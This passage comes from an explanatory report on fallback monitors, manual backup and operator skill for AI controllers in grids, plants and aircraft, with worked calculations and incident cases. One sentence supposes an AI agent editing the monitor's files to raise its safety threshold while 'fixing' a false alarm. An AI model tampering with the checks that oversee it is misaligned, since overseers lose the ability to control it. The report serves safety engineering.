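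In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly, but can't prove this for a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then confirms that the result is in order, which is far easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

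Control is harder because there is often no quick way to check whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command takes effect, which is easier. If it could not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the complex controller gets "the benefit of doubt". Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the well-understood Boeing 747. Under the new controller, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the range of conditions the older design could handle.

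Engineers now use *runtime assurance* as a broader name for such methods. The basic calculation is short. Let *S* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. If the system is in state *x*, the AI proposes command *u*, and *F*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted next state, then the monitor

- passes on *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*;
- otherwise applies the simple controller's command.

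If the system starts in *S*, it stays in *S* at every step, because the AI's command passes only if it leads to a state in *S*, and the simple controller's command keeps the system in *S* by definition. The simple controller can therefore always recover.

This argument applies however the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues note that the monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again when the main controller changes. That makes runtime assurance attractive for AI models that vendors update every few months. It also offers an answer to the objection that nobody can assure an AI's behaviour in rare conditions, because engineers have to assure only the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

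The set *S* is smaller than the set of states within the limits, so a monitor that acts only after a limit is broken acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. For a vehicle with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). A train at 30 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, so its monitor has to act at least that far from the obstacle.

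The complex controller can also be a person. Sha treats human operators as components that nobody can verify. In Sha's example, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

In May 2016 an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had been shouting over the radio for the student to recover, but the student couldn't respond, much as an incapacitated operator can't respond to an alarm.

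### A tank at 80%

The storage tank shows how to calculate when a fallback has to start. The tank is 80% full and filling by 2 percentage points a minute, and its level must not exceed 95%. The fallback closes the inlet valve slowly to avoid damaging the pipes, so it needs 4 minutes to stop the rise. The engineers add 1 minute of margin.

If the level could keep rising at the full rate during those 5 minutes, it would rise by 10 points. The fallback therefore has to start at or below

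95 − 2 × (4 + 1) = 85%.

The tank reaches 85% after (85 − 80)/2 = 2.5 minutes and the limit after 7.5 minutes, but the last 5 minutes are reserved for the fallback.

An operator who needs 6 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act can't be the only safeguard. By then the tank is at 92%. If the level keeps rising at the full rate during the 4 minutes the valve takes to close, it reaches 100%. Even if the rise slows steadily as the valve closes, the level reaches 96%, which is still over the limit. A clearer screen might shorten the 6 minutes, but it would have to cut them by more than half to meet the deadline.

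The operator can still be useful if the warning comes earlier. An alert at 73% comes six minutes before the tank reaches 85% and 3.5 minutes before it reaches 80%. This gives the operator a chance to find a gentler remedy, and the automatic fallback starts at 85% if the operator hasn't found one.

Small changes in the assumptions move the deadline a lot.

| Assumption | Start the fallback when the gauge reads | Time left from a reading of 80% |
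|---|---|---|
| As above | 85% | 2.5 minutes |
| The gauge may read 2 points too low | 83% | 1.5 minutes |
| The monitor checks only once a minute | 83% | 1.5 minutes |
| The inflow could suddenly increase, raising the level by 3 points a minute | 80% | None |
| A faster valve stops the rise in 2 minutes | 89% | 4.5 minutes |

The fourth row matters most for an AI controller, because the AI can change the inflow itself. A monitor that uses the current rate of rise will be wrong if the AI then opens the valve further, so it should use the highest rate that the AI's next command could cause. The last row shows that a better fallback lets the AI fill the tank further, to 89%, without interruption.

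The monitor could gradually restrict what the AI may do instead of switching suddenly at 85%. Rearranging the rule gives a maximum rate of rise for each level, (95 − level)/5 points a minute. The level may therefore rise by up to 2 points a minute at 85% but only 1 at 90%. This works if the valve can respond quickly enough to keep the rate below the cap as the cap falls.

### Handing control back

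After the fallback has lowered the level, the system needs a rule for when the AI may resume control. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the level is below 85%. But the AI may then refill the tank to 85%, which triggers the fallback again. This rapid switching, which engineers call *chattering*, wears out the valve and makes it hard for an operator watching the screen to tell whether the AI or the fallback is in control.

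Hobbs and colleagues call that rule *unlatched*. A *latched* fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the level staying below 75% for ten minutes, and can also require an operator's confirmation. Latching reduces performance somewhat, since the AI may be fit to resume long before it is allowed to. But when nobody has explained an AI's error, requiring a person to hand control back is worth the delay, because the cause is probably still there. MCAS instead resumed on its own after five seconds, relying on the same faulty sensor.

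Sources disagree about whether gradual restriction avoids chattering. Hobbs and colleagues recommend methods that compute the smallest safe change to each command, partly because the result varies smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chattering among the drawbacks of such methods. Whether chattering occurs may depend on the equipment and how often the computation runs, so a plant would need to test the method on its own valves.

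Operators may also switch off a fallback that takes over too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system. Its designers therefore ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out when an intervention would feel needless, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They set the system to act when less than 1.5 seconds remained, which is later than an alert pilot would have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a less protective mode for low flying or turn the system off, and the display shows when a recovery starts and ends.

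A control room can't reuse the 1.5-second figure, but its engineers could apply the same method by replaying past shifts and counting how often the fallback would have taken over from an operator who already had the problem under control.

### What limits the monitor

The guarantee assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the state of the system. If the tank's gauge sticks at 80%, the AI and the monitor will both receive a reading of 80% while the tank overflows. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and distribution shift also affect the model of the world that software builds from sensor data. So a monitor that relies on an AI's interpretation of a camera image can repeat the AI's mistake. A separate float switch at 85% would be cheap protection for the tank. It wouldn't measure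 rates or make predictions, but it would still work if the gauge failed.

The prediction also has to be right. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. In 2003, FirstEnergy's lines touched trees while carrying less than their rated load, so even a perfect monitor of those ratings would not have prevented the contact. Engineers can allow for some error by having the monitor consider a range of possible next states, but a wider range makes it intervene sooner and more often.

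*S* is hard to calculate for large systems. A grid's state includes thousands of voltages and flows, compared with the tank's single level and rate. Engineers can work out a safe region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues say that the usual methods scale poorly and may produce a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every step. This handles changes better, but predictions become less accurate further ahead.

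A fallback that protects one limit can also breach another. Before the Iberian blackout, operators damped the oscillations with measures that raised the voltage. An automatic fallback designed only to damp oscillations could have raised the voltage too, and done so faster. Auto GCAS has rules for such conflicts. For example, it never pulls up during aerial refuelling.

Finally, the same event might disable the AI, the monitor and the fallback together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Running two copies of the same program doesn't help if both contain the same bug. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, cites nuclear industry experience that such shared software faults are the dominant common-cause concern. The established defence is to build the backup differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that faults in learned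 components tend to be correlated. Two neural networks trained on the same records may both fail in the same storm, even if different companies built them.

Sha sets three conditions for the simple controller. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The first condition is harder to meet when the complex software is an AI agent than when it is an ordinary controller. An agent that can edit files on the monitor's computer could raise the 85% threshold, perhaps while trying to fix what it takes to be a false alarm.

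### Experiments with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried to meet these conditions on a single chip. Their software divides the chip into two isolated parts. One part runs neural networks under an ordinary operating system, which the researchers assume is untrustworthy. The other part handles the sensors, the monitor, the simple controller and the commands to the motors. If the neural network does not respond in time, the simple controller takes over, as Sha's slow sorting program does.

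They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the simple controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so its monitor used limits on speed and distance to obstacles. In both cases, the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the learned part. The rover is more like a control room in that its safety depends on limits engineers chose by judgement, without proof that they cover every danger.

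Jäger and colleagues worked on a weakness that the tank also has, which is that the fallback's abilities limit how freely the AI can operate. Their design for mobile robots picks the most suitable of several trusted controllers for the situation, which enlarges the region in which the learned controller may act. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, including when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

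Researchers are also applying the pattern to larger AI models. Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda, not yet an experiment, for using it around systems that contain language models or similar models, with a verified controller ready to step in. In *GURU*, AI agents propose an answer, a validated solver provides the trusted alternative, and a set of rules decides between them. With a similar design for the 107% line, an agent would suggest the switching, a conventional program would already have a tested remedy, and fixed rules would allow the agent's plan only if that remedy would still work afterwards.

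These experiments are good evidence that the switching works but weak evidence that engineers could write an adequate monitor for a control room, because robots on a test floor are far simpler than a grid or a chemical plant. Google's cooling system is closer to a control room, since it ran in working data centres with local safety checks and conventional rules that could take over. But those rules could cool the building indefinitely, though less efficiently. A grid operator would need a fallback nearly as dependable for a network whose layout changes every day.

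## Manual backup for emergencies

A fallback has to keep a system safe for the next few minutes, while manual backup has to run it for hours or weeks. At the storage tank, the fallback is closing the inlet valve. If the gauges and computers are still down the next morning, someone has to measure the level by hand, someone else has to take over after 12 hours, and a manager has to decide which customers go without while output is low.

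### Five steps down

An AI failure rarely disables a control room's other systems, so the control room needs intermediate options between relying on AI advice and shutting down. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. It also tells them to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their incident response plans.

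The table shows possible steps for a transmission grid. The last column gives the share of normal peak demand that the grid could serve. These figures are invented, and each operator would have to work out its own.

| Step | When to move to it | Who runs it | Demand served |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | Normal operation | The usual shift | 100% |
| Conventional software: operators look for remedies themselves and test them in the simulator | The AI stops, or a detector shows that its model no longer fits the grid | The usual shift and one extra operator | 95% |
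| Written rules: operators follow fixed limits and switching sequences | The simulator has failed, but readings and remote switching still work | Extra operators, and an engineer who knows what the rules assume | 85% |
| Local hand control: crews read meters and work switches at the substations | The control room can't see the grid, can't operate it or can't trust its own commands | Crews in shifts, and people in the control room to take their calls | 70% |
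| Orderly shutdown: crews disconnect areas in a set order | Crews can't keep the grid within its limits, or fuel is running out | The same crews, and staff at the power stations that can restart the grid | Priority customers only |

Output falls at each step mainly because people have less information about the grid and get it later. A written rule might be "if line A is out, keep the flow from the north below 800 MW". Engineers have to choose a limit that is safe in the worst plausible case, so on most days it is lower than it needs to be.

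Delays in getting readings matter more under manual control. If 30 substations report by phone and each call takes three minutes, three people taking calls need 30 minutes to hear from all of them. If a line's loading can rise by 25 percentage points in that time, operators have to keep it at 75% or less at each reading to avoid an overload before the next one.

If the AI has a bug, operators need to fall back only one step, but if an intruder may be controlling the switches, they may have to go straight to manual control, with crews setting the substation equipment to ignore remote commands. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, point out that grid operators have long known what to do when lightning breaks something, but not when somebody else is controlling the system. They suggest that a utility that detects such manipulation might stop planned maintenance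 and run more cautiously until it has checked its equipment, or even switch off a line.

### What the backup needs

Much of what is known about running a power grid without its computers concerns restarting it after a blackout. The US energy regulator FERC (2017) worked with NERC to study how eight utilities would do this without SCADA or the software that analyses the state of the grid. All eight said they could, but that it would take longer and need more people. They had volunteered for the study, and most had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises, so their confidence was largely untested. The study did not cover AI, but a control room that lost its AI along with its other computers would face the same practical problems.

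Crews can read voltages and currents from meters at the substation, and power station staff can report the grid's frequency. Substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so one utility gave its operators conversion tables.

Without SCADA, nearly everything depends on people talking to each other. The utilities worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite phones would have too little capacity once everyone was using them. Utilities with SCADA also had their own wireless systems for reaching crews. FERC suggests setting an order for trying each method, such as landline, then wireless, then satellite phone.

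Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but the utilities expected a full restoration to take more than a day even with SCADA working. A substation with only an eight-hour battery would therefore have no backup power for 16 of the first 24 hours, unless the crew switched off equipment to make the battery last longer or grid power returned. Some utilities had installed generators at the substations most important for restarting the grid. Generators need fuel, which deteriorates in storage. One utility pointed out that a priority contract with a fuel supplier is little help if the supplier's pumps have no electricity or its trucks are stuck behind an electric garage door.

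Some utilities kept paper diagrams and instructions at substations, and one had its crews carry restoration procedures in their vehicles. In the control room, staff would mark up printed diagrams to show which lines were live. Some utilities assigned people, called "pinners", to do this with coloured pins.

AI advice makes paper records harder to maintain. If a tool like GridOptions changes the layout of several substations every day, last month's diagram will be out of date. The control room could print the current layout at every shift change. It could also keep one standard layout on paper, with written steps for returning to it, though crews would still need to know the current layout before they began.

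Staffing each of 30 substations around the clock with a two-person crew takes 120 people a day in 12-hour shifts, the length that most of the utilities planned for. One utility planned to use fewer people by keeping crews permanently only at "base" substations and making regular inspection rounds of others nearby. If six bases each have one crew that stays and one that drives around four other substations, the same grid needs 48 people a day. However, readings from the substations on a round may be a couple of hours old.

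Crews also have to eat and sleep. Substations often have a cot or two but generally lack enough food, water and toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power.

Someone has to decide in advance what to keep running. For a power grid, the list usually starts with what the grid depends on. The utilities gave priority to nuclear plants, which need outside power, and to the stations that pump natural gas through pipelines. A gas-fired power station can't help restart the grid if a power cut has stopped its fuel supply.

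Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that needs an internet connection. CISA recommends asking vendors whether their products can work on site without a connection, and specifying in the contract when the operator may disable the AI features. If a valve controller works only with its AI switched on, operators can't carry out the second step in the table for that valve.

### A tenth of failures in common

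A backup is useful only if it still works when the main system has failed. Suppose each of them is out of action 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of the time. That is about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply, a network or a piece of software. The shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each also fails separately about 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.008% of the time. In total, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as much as before.

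Almost all of the 0.11% comes from the shared cause, so making the backup more reliable hardly helps. Even if the backup never failed by itself, both systems would still be out 0.1% of the time. Halving the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, cuts the total to about 0.06%. Separating the backup from the main system is therefore often the best way to spend money on improving it.

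These are averages over the year. A storm that floods the control centre may also block the road to the backup site, so the shared part is probably larger in an emergency than on an ordinary day.

### UK air traffic, August 2023

A backup that runs the same software as the main system can fail in the same way, as happened with the UK's flight-plan system on 28 August 2023. The system, conventional software without AI, received a flight plan whose route included two places with the same code. It could not work out the route and shut down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup received the same plan and also shut down within seconds.

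Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, and the system had about four hours of flight plans stored. Staff at NATS, the company that controls most UK air traffic, then had to enter new plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with about 400 for the software, so NATS limited the number of flights. Engineers restored the system after about six hours. By then the disruption had spread well beyond the UK, and it eventually affected more than 700,000 passengers.

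The manual backup kept people safe but could process only about 15% as many flight plans as the software. If plans had kept arriving at 400 an hour, the backlog would have grown by 340 every hour, so the backup could work only if NATS turned flights away. NATS had no second program that would handle a bad plan differently, for example by setting it aside for a person to review and moving on to the next. It also had no one on site who could fix the fault, and the on-call engineer had to travel in after failing to fix it remotely.

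### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, which then had to run its plants with far less computing. Again, no AI was involved. Its smelters kept producing at close to normal rates, with staff doing more work by hand. But the division that presses aluminium into shapes for customers ran at about half its normal output in the first days and at 70 to 80% after a week, and one of its units almost stopped. The company put the cost at tens of millions of dollars and took months to restore all its systems.

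The presses mostly still worked and workers had metal, but many plants had lost access to their orders and had no reliable list of what to make. Staff used whatever they had on paper, and some retired employees who remembered older methods came back to help. The backup lacked an offline copy of ordinary business records, which an engineer planning for the loss of a control system could easily overlook. For a grid operator, the equivalent might be the outage schedule or the phone numbers of large customers.

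Norsk Hydro also shows why the last step in the table doesn't suit every plant. The metal in a smelter's cells solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours, and restarting the cells is slow and expensive, so manual backup has to keep the process going.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. One company lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's body for sharing security information. The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Lee and Conway, who helped write the report, give the total time as six hours and say this was possible largely because the operators still knew how to run the grid by hand.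 Lee now runs a company that sells security for industrial systems, but this explanation credits the operators, not a product.

The intruders had also attacked the means of recovery. They erased computers, ruined devices that linked substations to the control room, used the network connection of backup power units to schedule an outage, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report power cuts. A person at a substation could still close a breaker, because that required none of the damaged equipment.

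The distributors had no quick way to restore automation and, according to Lee and Conway, went without it for almost a year. Keeping a stock of spare communication devices off the network would presumably have shortened that time.

The outage was also small. E-ISAC rates its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it was short and affected few customers. Closing breakers across three distribution networks is much easier than rebuilding a national transmission grid, so the case is good evidence that manual control works for distribution networks but weak evidence that it would work for a national grid.

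### Returning to AI operation

After days or months of manual operation, the AI may give bad advice even if it is working properly, because the grid has changed while it was off. CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Manual operation produces many such changes in a short time, as crews move switches, bypass damaged equipment and connect customers by unusual routes.

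Some of these changes will be missing from the records. Suppose crews carry out 200 switching operations, and each has a 99% chance of being logged correctly. On average, two entries will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is about 13%. An AI that loads its network model from that log will probably start with an error like the one in the coupler example.

A careful return could go as follows:

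1. Engineers find out why the AI or its computers failed, and reload the software from a copy that they know is good.
2. Crews compare the actual position of every switch with the network model, beginning with the substations where people worked by hand.
3. The AI goes through another trial run on live data, with its advice hidden from operators, while engineers compare its predictions with the measurements.
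4. Operators get the advice back for one region or one function at a time, and check each recommendation in full at first.
5. A named person decides when the AI is back in normal use, and everyone knows what would make them switch it off again.

The third step should last long enough to include a busy evening and a quiet night, since a model can be right about only one of them. After almost a year without automation, as in Ukraine, that would not be enough. The demand data used for training would be a year old, and the records from the manual period would be full of gaps. Engineers would also have to mark the manual period in the data, or the model would learn to treat running lines at 75% as normal practice.

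The list needs to be on paper, with boxes to tick, because people forget steps, as the MISO analyst did in 2003.

Running by hand is expensive and tiring, so there is some pressure to return to normal operation quickly. But if they didn't know what had disabled SCADA, some utilities in FERC's study might keep the restored parts of the grid as separate islands for a while, so that a second failure would take down only one of them. The same caution makes sense for an AI tool that has failed for unknown reasons.

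### What NERC requires

North American grid operators are legally required to prepare for losing their control centres and for restarting the grid. Most of the rules are in three NERC standards. *Loss of Control Center Functionality* covers backup control centres. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* covers restarting the grid from *blackstart* units, which are generators that can start without outside power. *System Restoration Coordination* covers the regional reliability coordinators, such as MISO, that oversee several grid operators.

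| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Moving to the backup | The backup must be fully working within two hours of losing the main control centre |
| Independence | The main and backup functions must not depend on each other |
| Testing the backup | Once a year, the operator times the move and runs the backup for at least two hours without a break |
| Restoration plan | A copy in both control rooms, a yearly review, and a check at least every five years that the plan would work |
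| Blackstart units | A test of each unit at least once every three calendar years |
| Training | Yearly for control-room operators; at least two hours every two calendar years for field staff who would have unusual tasks |
| Drills | Two a year for each reliability coordinator, which must ask each grid operator in its plan to join at least once every two years |

The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* still listed the same versions of all three standards in 2026. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), an August draft, lists nine projects that NERC expects to finish before it changes its procedures, and none of them revises these standards. But the plan includes AI tools among the main subjects of the next three years' work, so rules on AI may follow.

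For now, the requirements don't mention AI. A utility can meet them without practising for the loss of its AI tool, and they don't govern when the tool may start giving advice again. The restoration standard does require a procedure for handing operations back to the *balancing authority*, the body that keeps generation equal to demand. That procedure could serve as a model for a rule on when AI tools may resume giving advice.

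The standards also leave gaps that have nothing to do with AI. A two-hour test shows that the backup centre starts, but not that a utility could staff it for two weeks. An operator that loses one of its two centres without warning is not required to have a third, so it may run without a backup for some time. If it expects the loss to last more than six months, it has six months to submit a plan for replacing the lost centre.

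The independence rule covers data, communications and power as well as the building. It doesn't require different software, and another part of the same standard requires operators to keep the backup consistent with the main centre. Consistency is sensible because an operator who moves during an emergency needs familiar screens and an up-to-date network model, but it also means that an error in the main centre's model may already be in the backup. A utility could keep the screens the same but load the backup's network model by a different route, or keep yesterday's copy alongside today's.

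### The cost of idle capacity

The usual objection to manual backup is that companies pay for people and equipment they hardly ever use. Suppose a backup costs $2 million a year and would reduce the loss from a serious failure from $100 million to $30 million. It pays for itself if such failures happen more often than once every 35 years. If they happen once every 20 years, it saves an average of $3.5 million a year, before subtracting its cost. If they happen once every 50 years, it saves $1.4 million a year, so on financial grounds alone the company would do better to accept the risk.

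Nobody knows the true frequency well, because each company has had few such failures or none. A company may also leave out other people's losses. The $100 million should include what a blackout costs the grid's customers, which can be far more than the utility loses in sales.

Much of the backup capacity has other uses. The people who would take substation readings normally maintain lines or build new ones, and a substation generator is as useful after an ice storm as after a computer failure. NERC also allows grid operators to contract for backup functions, so several small utilities might share the expense. If they all depend on one contractor, though, a regional emergency could leave them competing for the same workstations.

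AI also creates a less visible problem, because demand can grow to depend on the extra capacity it provides. One reason to buy an AI tool is to carry more power on the same lines. Suppose a grid can serve 1,000 MW with AI advice and 950 MW without it, as in the second row of the table. While demand stays below 950 MW, switching off the AI is only an inconvenience. Once new factories and data centres raise demand to 1,000 MW, switching it off at the peak means disconnecting 50 MW of customers. Operators will then be reluctant to switch it off, even when they have good reason to doubt its advice.

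A grid operator can avoid this by reserving the last 50 MW for customers who have agreed to switch off at short notice in return for a lower price. The operator loses some income but can still use the step down.

### Systems too complex to run by hand

A stronger objection is that grids have become too complex for manual backup. They now have millions of solar panels and batteries, which a person with a phone and a paper map can't coordinate. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation by Kroposki, who directs a power systems centre at a US national laboratory, describes control rooms that can receive 1,000 alarms an hour and argues that operators need help most in an emergency. If he is right, switching to manual backup would take the AI away at the worst time.

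FERC's findings partly support the objection. Early in a restoration, the utilities could manage with paper and earlier simulations. As they joined up larger areas, they expected to rely increasingly on the live analysis software, and manually updating models to do the same work might become impractical. The drop in UK air traffic control to 15% of its usual flight-plan capacity also suggests that people can replace only part of what automation does.

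But the backup can run a smaller service than the main system does. NATS accepted fewer flights, and a grid operator can run separate islands with fewer customers connected. Each island is simpler to understand, although it needs its own reserves and can't borrow power from its neighbours. Engineers need to work out whether people could run a reduced version that would keep hospitals and water pumps going.

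Some functions, such as those of governors and protective relays, were never manual and can't be. Manual backup therefore relies on small automatic devices that work locally, without the control room. A utility that replaced these devices with AI controllers dependent on a central network would also lose manual control, probably without intending to.

AI could also be part of the backup. Kroposki proposes an assistant for grid operators that can run on a utility's premises or on a laptop. On a charged laptop with stored copies of the procedures and diagrams, it might save a tired operator a lot of searching. It would depend on readings that crews phoned in, and it would not protect against a failure caused by a flaw in a model it shared with the main AI.

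A few systems cannot be run manually, even in an emergency. Some fighter aircraft, for example, are unstable by design, and no pilot could fly one without its computers. The sensible backup for such systems is another automatic controller, built differently from the first. Most control rooms can still be run manually, but they could gradually lose that ability if they add demand that only the AI can serve or remove manual controls.

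## Keeping operators able to take over

Manual backup can also fail when all the manual controls still work, because operators no longer get any practice at using them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft with conventional automation, and most of its argument also applies to AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much of the work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These tend to be the hardest tasks. They take skill, which people build and keep by practicing on easier ones, but the automation now handles those. By the time it fails, a once-experienced operator may have lost that skill. Operators also need the most skill at that point, since they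 usually take over when something is wrong with the plant and they have to take unusual actions.

More reliable automation gives operators less practice at working without it. Suppose a control room has five crews. If its AI tool fails once a week, each crew works without it about ten times a year. If it fails once every five years, each crew does so once every 25 years on average. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

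Keeping AI in an advisory role only partly preserves operators' skills. Operators who approve recommendations still read the displays and do the switching, but they no longer search for remedies themselves. Bainbridge noted that people following a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had planned the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking.

Watching the automation doesn't keep people ready either. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice in time in 2003. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

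The argument depends on the claim that unused skills fade, and some fade much more than others.

### Three kinds of loss

*Manual skill* is the ability to adjust equipment smoothly. Bainbridge writes that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether such swings come from a fault or from their own misjudgement.

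*Diagnostic skill* is the ability to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. It depends on knowledge of how the system behaves, which people recall easily only if they use it often. They also learn this knowledge mainly by using it and seeing the results, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Even a highly skilled operator can lose awareness of the system's current state within a shift. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing.

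The coupler example shows why that time matters. The operator had to start reviewing the switching by 17:35 to finish before the overload at 18:00. Suppose the AI tool crashes at 17:20 and the operator, who has been busy with something else, needs 20 minutes to understand the state of the grid. The operator won't be ready until 17:40, which is too late, and more training in switching wouldn't help. An operator who had followed the grid all afternoon could start at once, with 15 minutes to spare.

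| What the operator loses | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | The storage tank's level overshoots when the operator sets the valve by hand | Hands-on practice |
| Diagnostic skill | The operator can't find a remedy for the overloaded line without the tool | Solving varied problems and learning which answers were right |
| Awareness | The operator doesn't know that a neighbouring line went out at noon | Staying involved throughout the shift, or a fallback that gives the operator time to catch up |

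### What happens when the automation stops

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI. People made decisions more slowly after the expert system failed, and the slowdown was associated with low awareness of the situation. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while using the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively receiving information instead of actively working with it. A laboratory task is probably too short for skills to fade much, so the experiment is better evidence about awareness than about skill.

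The evidence on skills that people have used little for years comes from conventional cockpit automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

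This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate. It supports the concern about diagnosis, which matters more than physical skill in a grid control room, where opening a switch takes little dexterity. However, the sample was small, and the pilots were tested only once, so the results can't show how much skill each had lost over the years. The pilots had also all learned to fly by hand, unlike a future operator who trains with AI from the first day.

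Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, suggests that poor understanding may be a bigger problem than lost flying skill. If that's right, hours of hand flying would address the smaller problem. The US aviation regulator encourages hand flying, but Petitt notes that pilots have limited opportunities for it.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

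The best-known study of skill loss with modern AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI to help spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They used the AI only on some dates, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

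The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients or a busier schedule could still explain it.

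Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had it. If the AI helps at all, different patients or hurried examinations may have lowered both rates measured after the AI was introduced. This is only a hint, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect from the same figures that trials of AI exaggerate its benefit because the unaided doctors in the comparison have already become worse.

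A later study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
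|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, and all of them had gained months of general experience by then, which could hide a loss.

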